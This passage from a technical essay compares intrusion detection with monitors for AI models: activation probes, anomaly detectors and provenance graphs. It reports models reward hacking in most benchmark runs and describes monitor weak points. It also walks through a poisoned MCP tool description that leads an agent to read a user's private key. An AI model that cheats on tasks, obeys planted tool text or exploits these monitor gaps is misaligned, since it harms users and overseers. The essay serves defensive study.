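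Cunningham and colleagues also changed how they trained the probe. Their labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe must score each token. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pulls the scores for that opening towards 0.5. They gave more weight to tokens that the probe already scored as harmful, so the opening hardly counted. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, probes with neither change missed the most attacks, and probes with both missed the fewest.

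Averaging also delays detection. In the example above, the windowed mean does not cross the threshold until the tenth harmful token. This delay hardly matters for a long answer about weapons, but an agent can delete a directory with a command of fewer than ten tokens.

The last two rules let training decide how much each token should count. Learned attention computes

u = Σ exp(q·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ) / Σ exp(q·xᵢ)

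where the learned vector *q* determines how much token *i* counts and the learned vector *v* determines what it contributes. The probe can keep running totals for the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it never has to reread earlier tokens. A simple form of recurrence resembles the running average:

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + gₜ · cₜ

The difference is that *h* is a list of numbers, *c* is new content computed from the current token, and the probe recomputes each *g* from that token. The probe can therefore retain an earlier request for thousands of tokens and update quickly when something important appears.

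The designers of host detectors also had to combine evidence from many events. The percentage of unseen windows is like a mean, and the score of the strangest window is a maximum. Using a maximum was safer for Hofmeyr and colleagues than it is with a probe, because each of their windows already covered ten events. They also observed that an attack's unseen windows come in bursts. A sliding average over tokens depends on harm coming in bursts too.

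### What the Iris probe caught

The Iris Cyber Probe, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, is recurrent. It compresses the 5,120 numbers for each token into 64 and feeds those into a memory of 128 numbers. The probe has about 350,000 learned weights.

Reflection AI trained it on 52,387 agent conversations with a total of 2.1 billion tokens. Just over half came from deployment, about a third from a synthetic campaign, and the rest from outside vendors. In the campaign, an attacking model tried to lead a target agent into harmful cyber work. The attacking model could follow up on partial success, alter the results of the agent's tool calls, or return to an earlier point and try something else.

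Half of these conversations are longer than 18,600 tokens, so a single label for each would do little to locate the harm. A language model therefore split each conversation into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it assigned a label only if every branch led to the same verdict. This produced about a million labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

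For the main test, Reflection AI set each detector's thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. It compared the probe with several text monitors, including Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that received the policy and judged each chunk in a single call. The last two rows of the table come from a different test that used isolated requests.

| | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
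|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful isolated requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless isolated requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The gap of 20 percentage points in the first row somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. A fairer comparison uses the area under the ROC curve below a false-positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On that measure the probe still leads clearly on chunks, by 0.884 to 0.781, but its lead on whole conversations is smaller, at 0.950 to 0.910. The probe's main advantage is therefore in locating the harm within a conversation.

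The chunk labels account for much of this. When Reflection AI trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation, the score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while the score for whole conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. Recurrence also helped, as a probe that judged each token without memory scored 0.835 on chunks and one with learned attention scored 0.786.

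Most of the wrongly flagged chunks came from conversations that also contained harmful ones. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in those conversations, but only 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the developers read a selection of the flagged chunks, many seemed harmful, which suggests that the labelling model had missed them. The 93.1% figure also measures only how well the probe agrees with that model's labels under the policy. The probe was trained on a million such labels, while Kimi K3 was given only a prompt.

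On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-positive rates, which matter most. Reflection AI's test used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about security. The probe had the highest area under the whole ROC curve, 0.962, but below a false-positive rate of 10% all three text monitors scored higher, at 0.877 to 0.893 against the probe's 0.867. Kimi K3's lead of 0.010 is within the margin of error, while the best text monitor's lead of 0.026 is more substantial. The probe may have done worse here because it was trained on long agent sessions, and a single request has no earlier context for its memory to use.

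Reflection AI also replayed successful attacks on Beam that an outside red team had recorded. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking agent had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not show how well the probe would detect an attacker trying to evade it.

### When the model itself misbehaves

The Iris probe is meant to detect users who seek harm. Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which the model cheats even though the user may be honest. Its researchers ran three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs. Their broad definition included copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently, and reasoning about hidden tests.

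To find a signal for cheating, the researchers wrote simple synthetic examples of code and took the difference between two averages:

w = (mean activation on examples of cheating) − (mean activation on honest examples)

The result is a direction in activation space, and a probe can measure how far each new activation points along it. The direction might reflect an incidental feature of the examples, such as a style of code. To check this, Goodfire looked for the passages of ordinary internet text that produced the strongest signal. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither passage has much in common with the training examples except the idea of gaming a measure.

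Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by text monitors that read the model's chain of thought. That would be valuable, because a model can cheat without writing it down. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that models "know" when they are cheating. If a signal accompanies cheating and also responds to texts about cheating, the model represents the concept, but the signal may play no part in the decision to cheat.

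### Learning normal behaviour or learning harm

The largest difference in how the two fields score events is in the training data. The window method and the language models of system calls learn only from normal runs, while the probes from Anthropic, Reflection AI and Goodfire learn from examples of the harm they are meant to detect. The difference is smaller in practice than in research, since Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues found that commercial host detectors mostly match known attacks.

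Researchers in host intrusion detection had good reasons to start from normal behaviour. Recordings of attacks were scarce, new attacks kept appearing, and each system program had plenty of normal runs that varied little. The situation is almost the reverse for language models. Developers can generate thousands of harmful conversations and have another model label them, while the normal behaviour of a general assistant includes nearly everything people write about.

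Goodfire's figures show that the host intrusion detection approach could fail badly here. If a model cheats in more than half of its runs, a detector trained on those runs might even flag the honest ones.

An observation by Hofmeyr and colleagues also favours learning the attack. They recorded the same print program at the University of New Mexico and at MIT, and stored the windows of six calls that it normally produced at each site. The two stores had only 141 windows in common, which was 40% of one and 29% of the other. Yet the attack produced almost the same previously unseen windows at both sites, so they suggested that such windows could serve as signatures of known attacks.

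A probe trained on examples of harm may miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to include. Goodfire's probes seem to generalise to such cases, but a developer can't count on that. An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, which is a good reason to ask whether one can work on activations.

### Distance from normal activations

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly if a question mentioned one of a set of names like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned a name like "Bob". The detector was given only examples of correct behaviour on easy questions, with four of the Alice-like names. It then had to pick out the Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with names not in those examples.

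Their basic detector computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the normal activations, and scores a new activation *x* by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is ordinary distance, adjusted for how much normal activations vary in each direction. Suppose they usually vary by about 10 in one direction and, independently, by about 1 in another. A deviation of 5 then counts as 0.5 in the first direction and as 5 in the second. This adjusted distance serves roughly the same purpose for activations as the distance to the nearest stored window does for system calls.

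The table gives the best AUROC on each task among the detectors that had no access to the test questions in advance, with scores combined across layers. These figures are optimistic because Johnston and colleagues tried many such detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
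| Population of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558* |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.952 | 0.583* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572* |

In the cases with an asterisk, Llama had not learned to behave differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. The poor results for population and sentiment are real failures, because Llama did behave differently there. Averaged over all tasks, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions as a group did better, scoring up to 0.936 on Mistral, but an operator who wants to catch the first case of a new kind of misbehaviour has no such group.

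How well the method works seems to depend more on how far misbehaviour moves the activations, compared with their normal spread, than on how narrow normal behaviour is. The limited range of system programs suggests that narrowness matters, and the results on arithmetic fit that well. But the method did poorly on both models when the task was judging the sentiment of a text, which is also narrow. Where the activations from normal behaviour and misbehaviour overlapped closely, no detector did well, and changing the distance formula made little difference. Two quite different formulas gave scores with a correlation of 0.97.

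The experiments also show two ways that distance from normal can mislead. First, a high score can come from a superficial cue. In an earlier version of the task, the only names were Alice and Bob, and detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying which name was in the prompt. Several tasks became much harder when more names were added. Second, a detector may react to harmless novelty. On the population task, the activations in a middle layer of Mistral separated correct from faulty behaviour along one direction, and easy from hard questions along another. A distance measured across all directions combines both differences, so a question that is merely harder than usual looks more suspicious. Host detectors have the same problem with new software and new habits.

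Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in higher-stakes ones. The faulty rules in their experiment were artificial and had simple triggers, so real misbehaviour may well be harder to detect.

### Shared rules over activations

In host security, analysts also write and share rules, which require neither a model of normal behaviour nor a large set of attacks. Snort applies such rules to network traffic, and YARA applies them to files. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to activations.

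Their system first trains a classifier to recognise 23 simple elements of what a model is doing, such as making a threat, building trust, creating content or dealing with taxes. For each element they collected a few hundred short texts and had the model revise them while thinking about that element, which gave clearer activations than simply feeding it the texts. The classifier reads the output of the attention step in several layers (not the attention weights) and decides for each token which elements are present. Rules then combine the elements with "and" and "or":

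- **Tax scam:** threatening *and* taxation
- **Phishing:** creating content *and* (telling someone to click *or* telling someone to provide something *or* personal information)

In most of the experiments, each rule applied to the whole conversation. If the classifier detects taxation near the beginning and a threat 2,000 tokens later, the tax rule fires. This catches scams that unfold slowly, but the rule ignores order and distance, so it would also fire if the two were unrelated.

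On Mistral 7B, GAVEL reached an average AUROC of 0.99 over nine kinds of misuse and flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related topics. A classifier that learned the nine kinds of misuse directly from activations had nearly the same AUROC, 0.97, but flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% for phishing. This supports the idea that detecting small, well-defined elements gives fewer false alarms than detecting broad categories of harm.

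However, the low false-positive rates depend on the test conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote both those conversations and the classifier's training texts. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, which would be far too many for a service with millions of users. It flagged 0.8% of a second collection.

When given instructions on what to look for, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category. They did not test attackers who try to cause harm without triggering the elements, but list this as future work.

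People can share a Snort rule and get the same result on every machine, because the rule checks whether a pattern is in the traffic. They can also share GAVEL's rules and training texts, but each model's owner has to train a new classifier, and each term in a rule is an estimate that may be wrong. The same texts and rules worked on four models, and the classifier recognised the elements in Spanish and Mandarin after training on English alone. A shared rule can therefore save a lot of work, but each owner still has to measure how well it performs on their own model.

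Looking for a local burst of evidence, rather than relying on a single event or an average over the whole run, carries over well from system calls to activations. Training a detector only on normal behaviour carries over much less well, because on activations it has worked on some simple tasks and failed on others that look just as simple.

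## Joining system events in a provenance graph

A detector that reads one stream can find a burst of odd events, but the download attack's events are spread across several streams. The browser fetched the invoice, the desktop started it, and process 4127 read the passwords. A provenance graph joins these streams wherever their events involve the same file, process or connection.

### Building the graph

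Eight log lines from the attack are enough to build a small one:

| Line | Time | Subject | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:01 | browser | receives data from | file-sharing site |
| 2 | 09:14:02 | browser | writes | invoice file |
| 3 | 09:15:30 | desktop | starts, from the invoice file | process 4127 |
| 4 | 09:15:31 | process 4127 | reads | password file |
| 5 | 09:15:33 | process 4127 | sends data to | outside address |
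| 6 | 09:15:40 | process 4127 | writes | startup script |
| 7 | 09:16:05 | browser | receives data from | video site |
| 8 | 09:20:10 | desktop | starts, from the startup script | process 4388 |

The program that builds the graph creates a node when it first meets a process, file or connection, and then adds edges for each event. For tracing, an edge has to point the way that data or control moves. A write therefore runs from the process to the file and a read from the file to the process, although the process is the subject of both. Line 3 produces two edges, one from the desktop, which started the process, and one from the invoice file, which supplied its code. Line 8 does the same. The eight lines become ten nodes and ten edges, and the path that matters most is

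file-sharing site → browser → invoice file → process 4127 → outside address

### Tracing back to the cause and forward to the damage

Suppose a detector raises an alert about line 5. Analysts then have to search the event logs for the root cause before they can tell whether the attack is real. Goyal, Wang and Bates (2024), in *R-CAID*, note that a provenance graph can help automate this work. The search runs backwards from the outside address, and at each node it follows only edges that are older than the one it arrived by:

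1. Process 4127 sent the data at 09:15:33.
2. Before then, process 4127 had taken input from the desktop, the invoice file and the password file.
3. The browser had written the invoice file at 09:14:02, before the desktop ran it.
4. Before writing the file, the browser had received data from the file-sharing site. Its contact with the video site came two minutes later, so the trace leaves that site out.

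The search has now reached the likely entry point, but it has also picked up the desktop and the password file, which did not help cause the attack. The password file still belongs in the trace because its contents may have left the machine with the message.

To find the damage, the program starts at the invoice file and follows edges forwards, each newer than the last. It reaches process 4127, then the outside address and the startup script, and finally process 4388. The backward trace could not have found process 4388, since nothing flowed from it to the outside address. An analyst who stopped only process 4127 would have left process 4388, the attacker's second program, running.

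Each trace can also be used to check the other. Only five nodes appear in both a forward trace from the file-sharing site and a backward trace from the outside address, and they are the five on the path above. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against labels of this kind in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They count a process as part of the attack if both traces reach it. If only the forward trace reaches it, they count it as contaminated and leave it out of the scores. The method requires already knowing where the attack began and ended, so it suits labelling better than detection.

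### When everything seems to depend on everything

The example is simple because the browser did so little. Suppose instead that it contacts 300 sites in a day and saves 40 files, each from a single site, so there are 40 true links between sites and files. The system log records only that the browser received data and wrote files, so any of the 300 sites could have influenced any of the 40 files, giving 12,000 possible links.

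Time order rules out some links, because a site cannot have influenced a file that the browser saved before contacting it. If contacts and downloads are spread evenly over the day, this rule removes about half of the pairs but still leaves about 6,000 possible links, or 150 for every true one. The links multiply again when other long-running programs open some of the files, and when programs use the few system files that nearly every program shares. Researchers call this growth "dependency explosion". Because of it, tracing one alert can return most of the programs and files on the machine.

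Pruning makes the graph smaller. If process 4127 reads the password file in 500 small pieces, the log contains 500 events, but one edge can replace them as long as nothing else changed the file or the process in between. Orthrus, a detector discussed below, similarly drops redundant edges while preserving the order of events. Such pruning saves storage and computing time but doesn't remove any false links, so the browser still connects every site to every later file. To cut those links, an analyst needs either more information about what happened inside the browser or some reason to follow one edge and ignore another.

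### Combining unlike records

The browser's log can supply the missing information. Its download history might show that the browser fetched the invoice from the file-sharing site at 09:14:01 and saved it under a certain name. A program can match this entry to line 2 by process, file name and time, which narrows 300 possible sources to one. The match depends on the accuracy of the two clocks and the browser's log. An attacker who controls the browser can write false entries, although each would have to agree with a write that the kernel recorded independently.

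Records from different parts of the system also need a common format before a detector can score them together. Kairos, a detector that Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *KAIROS*, built and tested, reduces everything to three types of node and nine types of event:

- A process can start, close or clone another process.
- It can read, write, open or execute a file.
- It can send data to a network connection or receive data from it.

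Using types alone, a detector could not tell the password file from any other file, so detectors also turn names into numbers. Kairos splits a path such as /home/admin/clean into /home, /home/admin and the full path, converts each piece into a short vector with a fixed formula, and adds the vectors up. Two files in the same directory share most of their pieces, so their vectors are close together. Kairos encodes network addresses the same way, one group of digits at a time.

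Orthrus uses word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. According to the configuration that Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026), in *PIDSMAKER*, published, it reads the path and command line of a process, the path of a file, and the remote address and port of a connection. Each becomes a vector of 128 numbers. ANCHOR, which Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, developed, makes the resulting format explicit. It represents an event from node *u* to node *v* as

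f = [type of u, text of u, type of v, text of v]

A file read and a network message now have the same shape, so a single model can learn from both. But an attacker can choose names, so malware called "update" in a system directory may be represented similarly to harmless programs. This is one reason Cheng and colleagues wanted their detector to learn from behaviour as well.

Another approach keeps the records separate and combines only the detectors' scores. One detector might read system calls, another network traffic and a third the browser's log, and a final step adds their scores or takes the highest. Each detector can stay simple, and the system keeps working if one source fails.

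The scores need a common scale, however. Zheng and colleagues met this problem within a single graph. Their model predicted frequent events such as reads so well that normal reads had very low anomaly scores, while starting a program could score high on an ordinary day. ANCHOR therefore judges each type of event against its own normal range. A simple way to do this for any set of detectors is

z = (score − normal mean) / normal standard deviation

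If normal reads average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a read that scores 0.2 is 7.5 standard deviations above normal. If normal program starts average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a start that scores 1.4 is only one standard deviation above normal, despite its higher raw score.

Combining scores also discards the links between events, which a provenance graph preserves from the start. Unless each detector records which process it scored, three mildly odd scores at 09:15 produce the same strong alert whether they concern one process or three unrelated ones.

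### Kairos: predicting the type of each event

Kairos learns from harmless activity only. When a new event arrives, a neural network receives a description of the two nodes and their surroundings, without the event itself, and predicts which of the nine types the event will have. The anomaly score is the prediction loss:

loss = −ln p(actual type)

Language models of system calls use the same measure of surprise, but base it on the preceding calls rather than on a neighbourhood in the graph.

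The description of the surroundings combines a sample of up to 20 neighbours of each node, and the events that connect them, with a state of 100 numbers for each node. A small recurrent network updates this state whenever the node takes part in an event. Cheng and colleagues included the sample because an attacker who injects code into a trusted program doesn't change the program's name, so only the program's new interactions can reveal the attack. They included the state because a sudden flood of connections can produce the same graph as an equal number of connections over a normal period, so the detector also has to take account of timing.

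A single surprising event is weak evidence, since people do unusual things all the time. Kairos looks for surprises that are connected. It divides the log into windows of 15 minutes and marks a node as suspicious if it passes two tests. The node must take part in an event whose loss is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average, and it must be rare, as measured by

rarity = ln(N / (Nᵥ + 1))

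where *N* is the number of windows and *Nᵥ* is the number in which the node appears. With 400 windows, a node that has never appeared before scores 6.0, and one that has appeared in 399 scores 0.

Kairos puts two time windows in the same queue if they share a suspicious node, even if the windows are days apart. If the employee downloads the invoice on Monday and the theft happens on Thursday, the invoice file or the process can link the two windows. Kairos multiplies the scores of the windows in a queue, so three linked windows that score 2 each reach 8 and outrank an isolated window that scores 7. It raises an alarm when a queue's score exceeds a threshold.

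Cheng and colleagues tested Kairos on recordings from DARPA's exercises, in which a team simulated long, slow attacks. In one of them, the attackers broke in through Firefox, installed several programs, and came back days later to inject code into the mail program and scan the network. About 3,119 of the 32.4 million logged events belonged to the attack. Kairos kept the high-loss events from the suspicious queue, grouped those that were densely connected, and produced a summary of 29 edges and 20 nodes. The summary left out some steps of the attack and included some activity that DARPA's account does not mention, but a person can read it in minutes.

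This way of limiting dependency explosion uses the detector's own scores, in addition to time order, to select edges. If an essential step of the attack is scored as ordinary, it drops out and the path may break there.

### Orthrus: scoring individual nodes

A flagged queue in Kairos can contain thousands of nodes, most of them harmless. In *Orthrus*, Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that identifies the few nodes involved in the attack. One DARPA recording, CADETS, contained 68 such nodes among 268,153.

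Orthrus builds the graph, removes redundant edges and converts the text of each node into a word2vec vector. For each new event it then takes a sample of the most recent earlier events at each endpoint. A graph neural network, which computes a vector for a node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, combines them:

hᵥ = W₁xᵥ + Σ αᵤ (W₂xᵤ + W₃eᵤᵥ)

Here *xᵥ* is the node's text vector, *xᵤ* is a neighbour's text vector, and *eᵤᵥ* is the features of the event between them. The *W*s are learned weights. The *αᵤ* sum to 1 and determine how much each neighbour counts, like attention weights in a language model, with neighbours in place of earlier tokens.

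A second network takes the vectors of both endpoints and predicts the event's type, and the loss again serves as the anomaly score. For the download attack, the results might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Event | Actual type | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| browser saves the invoice | write | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| process 4127 runs the invoice file | execute | 0.01 | 4.61 |
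| process 4127 reads the password file | read | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| process 4127 contacts the outside address | send | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Running the invoice gets the highest score, because programs open and read such documents but hardly ever execute them. The theft itself gets the lowest, because programs that access a password file nearly always read it, so the event's type is easy to predict even when the wrong program does the reading. An unfamiliar process may make the network less certain, but it isn't guaranteed to. Predicting an event's type is a stand-in for judging whether the event should have happened, so an attack made up of the usual operations on each object could score low throughout.

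Each node's score is the highest loss among its events. In the example, process 4127 and the invoice file both score 4.61. Orthrus sets a threshold at the highest score from a separate period of harmless activity and flags every node that scores above it.

Next, Orthrus divides the flagged nodes into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that here groups the nodes' scores around two centres. If five nodes score 10.1, 10.3, 10.4, 17.8 and 18.5, Orthrus reports the last two and dismisses the others as unusual but harmless. This reduces false alarms during an attack, but it can mislead when there is no attack, because K-means still produces an upper cluster. Guerra and colleagues switched this step off in their tests, partly because there may be no attacks in real use.

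Finally, Orthrus traces causes and effects from the reported nodes and gives the analyst a short summary of the likely attack. Two of its developers, Bilot and Pasquier, report in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) that Orthrus found at least one node of every attack in six DARPA recordings, with fewer false alarms than five earlier detectors.

This performance requires large machines. PIDSMaker, the research framework that runs Orthrus and seven other detectors, needs at least 100 gigabytes of memory for the smallest recordings and 500 for the largest. It keeps most of the data in memory to save time, so a product could manage with less. Speed is a harder problem, because these detectors must run their neural networks after every event to raise an alarm immediately. Bilot and Pasquier argue that this does not scale as the number of computers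 grows.

### Velox: leaving out the neighbourhood

The obvious check is to remove the expensive part and see how much worse the detector gets. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, built eight detectors into one framework and recombined their parts, in experiments that took 453 days of computing. The result was Velox, which differs from Orthrus mainly in what it may use for its prediction:

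Orthrus: p(type | text of both endpoints, recent events around them)

Velox: p(type | text of both endpoints)

Velox converts the two names into word2vec vectors and passes them to a small neural network. It has no memory and does not sample neighbours. The loss is the anomaly score, as before.

The developers compared the systems by attack detection precision (ADP), which measures how many attacks a detector finds at each level of precision. A detector that ranks at least one node of every attack above all harmless nodes scores 1, and one that finds attacks only along with a very large number of false alarms scores close to 0. Velox and Orthrus both scored close to 1 on CADETS, but Velox used far less time and memory. Bilot and colleagues found that the simple network matched or beat the best earlier results on five of seven DARPA recordings.

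Its developers had not expected names alone to reveal such attacks. They suspected that the recordings made detection easier, because the background activity is partly synthetic and the attacks are conspicuous. A program with an odd name in an odd place may therefore stand out more than it would in a real company.

Guerra and colleagues tested that suspicion with an even simpler detector, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not occur in the training period. They compared it with Velox, Orthrus and their own new graph model, Theseus, which combines each node with its immediate neighbours and compares all the nodes in a 15-minute snapshot. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It also shows how many name and path fields in each recording contained text.

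| Recording | Text fields filled | Allowlist | Velox | Orthrus | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| THEIA | 87% | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four recordings. The learned detectors scored low mainly because they found few of the processes in each attack. The allowlist found most of the malicious processes on Trace and THEIA, but only 6% of the processes it flagged on Trace and 18% on THEIA were malicious. Velox looks better if one alert per attack is enough. On CADETS, 88% of the processes Velox flagged were malicious, compared with 43% for the allowlist.

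The last row is the best evidence for richer models. On THEIA, the recording with the most complete text, Theseus ranked attack processes far above harmless ones. Its average precision, which is high when attack processes sit at the top of the ranking, was 0.551, compared with 0.028 for Velox and 0.003 for Orthrus. Lowering its threshold to 60% of the original value would have raised its F1 to 0.623, more than twice the allowlist's, but the researchers could only see this from the test results. An allowlist also misses attackers who use programs already on the machine.

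Even so, the THEIA results do not show that the graph explains Theseus's advantage. Orthrus also uses a graph, and it came last on the same data. Theseus differs from Orthrus in how it weights the text, how it combines nodes and what it reconstructs, and any of these differences could explain why it did better.

### How Velox's code leaked the number of events

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, September 2026) examined the released code of nine detectors and found that Velox received information it was not supposed to have. This complicates the comparison between Velox and Orthrus.

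Velox processes events in batches. A node can occur many times in a batch, sometimes as the source of an event and sometimes as the destination, but its text vector *x* is the same each time. The code should therefore give the network *x*. Instead, it averages the source copies into a temporary store, adds the destination copies to the same store without emptying it, and divides by the number of destination copies, *d*. For a node that occurs in both roles, the result is

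x̃ = (x + d·x) / d = (1 + 1/d)·x

A node that was a destination once has its vector doubled. At two occurrences the factor is 1.5, and at 100 it is 1.01. The vector's direction still encodes the text, but its length now roughly indicates the node's degree, which is the number of edges it has. The network therefore received information about a graph property that its design had deliberately left out. Orthrus stores source and destination vectors separately and does not have this fault.

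Moon and colleagues ran the original Velox code on made-up features all set to 1.0, and the output was 2.0 or 1.5 depending on the degree, as the formula predicts. PIDSMaker contains the same fault, so other studies that ran Velox through it may also be affected.

To see how much the leak could contribute, they trained a version of Velox that was given no names, only whether each node was a process, a file or a connection. They made pairs of training runs with identical inputs and starting values, one with the leak and one without. Nearly all of the detector's apparent skill came from the leak. Removing it lowered the average ADP from 0.220 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA. ADP fell in all five pairs on each recording, although the five THEIA runs produced only three distinct results.

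The effect on the real Velox was less uniform. With word2vec names and 40 pairs of runs on each recording, the correction lowered ADP on CADETS by 0.376, with a 95% interval from 0.269 to 0.472. On THEIA it raised ADP by an average of 0.006, with an interval from a loss of 0.112 to a gain of 0.115. The names on THEIA may already have provided the information that the leak added on CADETS, but the experiment can't establish that.

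### What survives the correction

Moon and colleagues then compared corrected Velox with Orthrus, using word2vec for both. E3 and E5 are two of DARPA's exercises.

| Recording | Orthrus, mean ADP | Corrected Velox, mean ADP |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS E3 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CLEARSCOPE E3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| THEIA E3 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| CLEARSCOPE E5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| THEIA E5 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

These scores are far below the near-perfect ones from 2025, partly because Moon and colleagues did not use the test answers to choose which stage of training to report. Orthrus leads on two recordings and Velox on three. The CADETS E3 and THEIA E3 rows come from 40 training runs per detector, and the other rows from five or ten. Even with 40 runs, the margins of error overlap slightly.

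Both detectors would often leave an analyst with a long list of nodes to check. On CADETS E3, an analyst reading down either detector's ranking would have to check about 1,200 nodes on average to find every attack. On THEIA E3, the average is 443 for Velox and more than 15,000 for Orthrus. On CLEARSCOPE E3, it is 47 for Velox and 15 for Orthrus.

Velox therefore remains a reasonable choice for a detector that needs little compute. It ignores neighbours and history but still performs comparably to a model that uses both, and nobody has shown that the added complexity improves detection enough to justify it across these recordings. With Kairos's path hashing instead of word2vec, corrected Velox reached an ADP of 1.00 on CADETS. On that recording, the method for converting names into numbers mattered more than whether the detector used neighbourhood information.

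Names alone are not enough to explain the released detector's results. Because of a fault, it also used each node's degree, which helped it a great deal on CADETS. Even the corrected version uses some of the graph's structure, since it scores pairs of nodes connected by an event and gives each node the highest loss among all its events. A designer could also make degree an explicit input, since counting events takes almost no computation. Moon and colleagues' results suggest that this might help on some machines and make no difference on others.

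The graph is still useful after an alarm, because Velox reports separate nodes without showing how they are connected, and someone still has to find the file-sharing site and process 4388. One sensible approach would be to score every event with a simple detector and trace causes only around an alert. This requires a complete log, but it doesn't require running a graph neural network over every event.

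Tracing an alert back to its cause and forward to its damage should also work for AI agents, wherever the surrounding software records which output became which input. A detector doesn't necessarily have to score the provenance graph, because even on hosts, simple detectors that look at one event at a time have often done as well as those that score the graph.

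## Joining activations, attention and tool calls in an agent

The software around an agent can log which tool ran, with which arguments, and what it returned. Between those events, everything the agent has read passes through one model, much as every site in the download example passed through one browser. The log alone therefore links each text in the agent's context to every later call. Activations and attention weights come from inside the model, so they may help narrow down those links.

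### One attack in three records

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to a model. Each server describes its tools in plain language, and the agent's software puts the descriptions into the model's context. An attacker who runs a server can hide a command in a description. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows one such attack from start to finish.

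A user asks the agent to create a directory. The description of an unrelated tool contains an instruction that the model must first read the file holding the user's private login key, as a "security check". The agent obeys by calling ReadFile, a legitimate tool, on the key, and never runs the poisoned tool.

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | ReadFile opened the private key after a request for a new directory | which text led to the call |
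| Activations | the model has probably met a planted instruction | where the instruction is, and whether the agent will obey it |
| Attention weights | the call drew heavily on the description of a tool that never ran | whether that text caused the call |

An analyst can see that something is wrong by comparing the call with the request. Finding the source is harder because the log contains no event for the poisoned tool. If the software also saved the tool descriptions, the analyst could read them, but an agent may have dozens of tools, and any of their descriptions could have influenced the call because all of them were in the context when the model wrote it.

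### How MindGuard builds a graph from attention

MindGuard tries to find the source of a tool call by using attention weights to measure how much the call draws on each piece of text. It uses the weights from when the model writes the call, before the tool runs.

1. It divides the context into sources: the user's request, each tool's description, and the result of each earlier call. It divides the call into two targets, the tool's name and the arguments.
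2. It merges the attention weights from all layers into one table, giving the middle layers the most weight because earlier research links them to meaning and inference.
3. It removes attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. A token counts as a sink if it is among the 80 that receive the most attention and the attention it receives is spread almost evenly.
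4. It computes the weight of the edge from each source *s* to each target *t* by squaring the attention weights and adding them up:

w(s, t) = Σ a_ij², over every token *i* in *t* and every token *j* in *s*

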